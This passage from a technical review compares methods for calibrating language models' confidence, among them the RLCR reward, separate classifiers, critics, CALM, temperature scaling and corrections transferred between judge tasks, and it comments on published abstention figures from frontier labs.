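The margins of error are mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so the smaller gaps mean little, but the answer probability is clearly a poor guide when evidence is missing. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get high probability whether or not the model had the paragraphs it needed. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, where the model has to recall facts, the answer probability ranks errors at or below chance, and a fitted temperature can't fix that. On the two mathematics sets, it ranks errors at least as well as RLCR does.

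The classifiers match RLCR on the questions with missing paragraphs, which most resemble their training data. RLCR beats them most clearly on TriviaQA, followed by GSM8K.

RLCR was badly overconfident on some sets of unfamiliar questions and badly underconfident on others, which its average ECE of 0.21 doesn't show. On SimpleQA it was right only 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, so its average confidence must have been around 45%. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, which implies an average confidence of about 60%. One correction for both sets would have to lower confidence on the first and raise it on the second. The RLVR model had a much better ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it was nearly always certain and the questions were easy.

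### Results on mathematics

The results are less favourable to RLCR when the training questions are mathematics problems. Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, then tested on three mathematics sets and five sets of other questions:

| | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other questions: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 52.5% |
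| RLVR, cross-entropy classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 52.5% |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 52.5% |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 50.9% |
| RLCR after fine-tuning on examples | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 43.8% |

On mathematics, every method was between 72% and 73% accurate. Both classifiers matched plain RLCR's ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones much better. RLCR caught up with them only after fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, which improved calibration everywhere but lowered accuracy on other questions by about seven points.

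Most of that lost accuracy came from a formatting problem. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding one line to the prompt, telling it not to do this, raised accuracy to 49.8%. But the ECE on other questions rose to 0.21 and the AUROC fell to 0.62, so with the new prompt, the model was only slightly better calibrated than plain RLCR.

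### Training confidence during or after the task

One experiment by Damani and colleagues falls between RLCR and a post-hoc fix. They trained the finished RLVR model further with the Brier score alone, applying the reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues likewise do not apply the reward to the answers. On HotpotQA, the further training gave an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of only 0.53, so the model had mostly learned to state its average accuracy. The separate classifiers, which started from the base model, reached AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66. As the researchers suggest, RLVR may therefore have made it hard for the model to learn varied confidence.

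The RLCR paper offers several possible reasons for the method's better results on unfamiliar questions. The model's accuracy keeps changing during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting. It can also use the same internal features to answer and to judge the answer, and it reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number. The paper tests the last reason by telling the RLCR model to skip this analysis. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets, while the average HotpotQA response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model's prompt helped only a little, with ECEs of 0.34 and 0.39, so most of the benefit comes from the reward.

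The advantage over plain RLVR also appeared in two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.48 to 0.20 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.65. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.71. These tests didn't include confidence classifiers, so the comparison with a separate predictor rests on one base model. The probe result is also narrow, because Damani and colleagues tried only a linear probe on the final layer. They cite earlier work that found strong signals of truthfulness at particular tokens, which a better probe might use.

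### The critic as a source of confidence

Some reinforcement learning algorithms already produce a separate predictor, because they train a critic to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and then compared the critic's estimates with stated confidence. They tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA's factual questions. They calculated ECE by smoothing over neighbouring confidences instead of using bins.

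| | BeyondAIME: ECE | Brier | AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.715 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.786 | – | – | – |
| Right-or-wrong reward, critic | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.881 | 0.665 | 0.525 | 0.734 |
| RLCR reward, stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.902 | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.704 |

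The RLCR reward raised the AUROC of stated confidence on BeyondAIME from 0.786 to 0.902 without reducing accuracy. This gain is better evidence for the reward than the drop in ECE, because a fitted temperature could have removed much of the ordinary model's ECE but couldn't have produced the gain in AUROC.

The critic did about as well without any change to the reward. It had the best ECE and Brier score on BeyondAIME. On two easier contests, AIME 2024 and 2025, stated confidence had slightly higher AUROCs (0.955 and 0.951, compared with the critic's 0.909 and 0.938), and each method had the lower ECE on one of the two. A developer who trains with an algorithm that uses a critic therefore gets a good confidence estimate for mathematics with almost no extra computation. GRPO doesn't train a critic, so a developer who uses it would have to train one separately.

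Neither kind of confidence was well calibrated on SimpleQA. The critic's ECE was 0.665, even though its AUROC was slightly higher than that of stated confidence. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, and the RLCR reward did raise the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.561 to 0.704. The model had therefore learned something about which facts it was likely to get wrong, but it still overestimated how many it knew. It was right only 6% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.459, so its average confidence must have been around 50%. Always stating 6% would have given a Brier score of about 0.05 instead of 0.341.

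The critic is also poor at locating errors, because its estimate falls when the reasoning runs into a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. Wu and colleagues did better by having the model rate each step of its final solution and training on the lowest rating. With GPT-5 judging which steps were correct, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 to 0.788. Training on the product of the ratings gave only 0.741, probably because the product can be suitably low for a wrong solution even when every rating is too high. For example, ten ratings of 80% multiply to 11%.

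### Fitted temperatures on new kinds of questions

Temperature scaling remains the cheapest correction for a language model whose token probabilities are available. It works very well if the labelled examples resemble the questions the model will receive. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested it on four preference-trained models, along with a training method of their own called CALM. In the matched test, both the examples used for fitting and the test questions were multiple-choice. In the other test, they used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and then tested on multiple-choice questions. The table gives ECE:

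| | Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | Vicuna 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched data, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Matched data, CALM | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |
| New data, no correction | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| New data, temperature scaling | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| New data, CALM | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

On matched data, temperature scaling beat CALM for all four models. On new data, CALM did best for three of them, and temperature scaling left two worse calibrated than they were with no correction. But Xiao and colleagues had tested the same four models and found that temperature scaling lowered ECE on a different dataset for all of them. The results may differ because moving from general instructions to multiple-choice questions is a larger change.

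CALM gives every token $y$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and offset $l_y$:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y/\tau_y + l_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau_k + l_k}}$$

Training then solves one problem inside another, so the method is called *bilevel*. The inner problem is to adjust the model's weights to lower cross-entropy on the training examples, given the current temperatures and offsets. The outer problem is to adjust the temperatures and offsets to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out inputs, while keeping the weights close to a solution of the inner problem. Solving this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Jin and colleagues approximate the solution with ordinary gradient steps.

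The outer problem doesn't use the correct answers. It pushes confidence down whether or not the model is overconfident, so the result depends on choosing settings that stop it at the right point. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. Mistral's accuracy on new data fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, a large loss in exchange for better calibration. Repeated runs also varied a lot for Mistral and Llama, although ECE improved on average for all four models.

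CALM was also tested on free-text answers, with training on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and testing on another, TriviaQA. Confidence was measured as the share of several sampled answers that meant the same thing. CALM's average calibration error was 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the original models. This comparison didn't include temperature scaling.

The same experiments cast doubt on an earlier method, calibration-aware fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues had reported that it gave these models ECEs between 0.024 and 0.065 on familiar questions. Jin and colleagues, whose team includes both of that paper's lead authors, measured about 0.24 for all four models on matched data. The two papers used different training and test questions, but a gap this large suggests that the method is sensitive to details of the setup.

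### Moving a correction between tasks

Companies increasingly use language models as judges, which grade other models' answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested what happens when a developer corrects a judge's stated confidence on one task and then uses it on another. Their main experiment had eight small judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarization, which made 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task. The average Brier score without correction was 0.414. The last column shows how often the correction made the Brier score worse:

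| | Average change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

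Fitting the correction on 16 labelled answers from the new task worked better than fitting it on 24 from another task. Temperature scaling also transferred between tasks much better than Platt scaling, probably because Platt scaling adds an offset that can reflect the old task's accuracy and carry it over to the new one. A high temperature only moves every confidence towards 50%.

Even the best correction left an average Brier score of 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%. The judges were small and started out so overconfident that removing nearly all their confidence improved their scores a lot. Each test used only 24 answers, so individual results are noisy.

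Platt scaling fitted on another task hurt better judges more. It worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and by 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet, Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task improved the score by 0.052 and never made it worse.

Comparing accuracy on the old and new tasks does not reliably show whether a correction will transfer. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, a judge gives half the answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%, and on the old task these match how often the answers are right. On the new task, the answers at 25% are right 75% of the time, and those at 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but every confidence on the new one is off by 50 points. In their experiments, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25 for answers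 from one model and 0.09 for answers from another, and neither was clearly different from zero.

### What the makers of frontier models publish

AI companies publish some figures on wrong answers and abstention for their newest models, but these are of little use for judging calibration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test called AA-Omniscience, in which the model answers factual questions on 41 topics without looking anything up. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of 50%, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely right than wrong.

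Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged a net score of 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score can hide such differences. For example, a model that gets 60% right and 3% wrong scores 0.57, the same as one that gets 78% right and 21% wrong.

A model can also top this kind of ranking just by knowing more. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience index but 15th on a related measure of how often a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which another Claude model, Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

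OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show the hallucination rate falling from 12.2% to 4.2% (The Next Web, 2026). Without the abstention rate, it is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from more correct answers and how much from declining more questions.

Outside researchers have measured calibration more directly, though usually on older models. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues found an ECE of 0.098 and an AUROC of 0.838 for GPT-5's stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate (54.5% compared with 43.8%), but it had an ECE of 0.451 and an AUROC of 0.556. Its stated confidence was therefore close to useless for finding its errors, and a ranking by accuracy would not have shown this.
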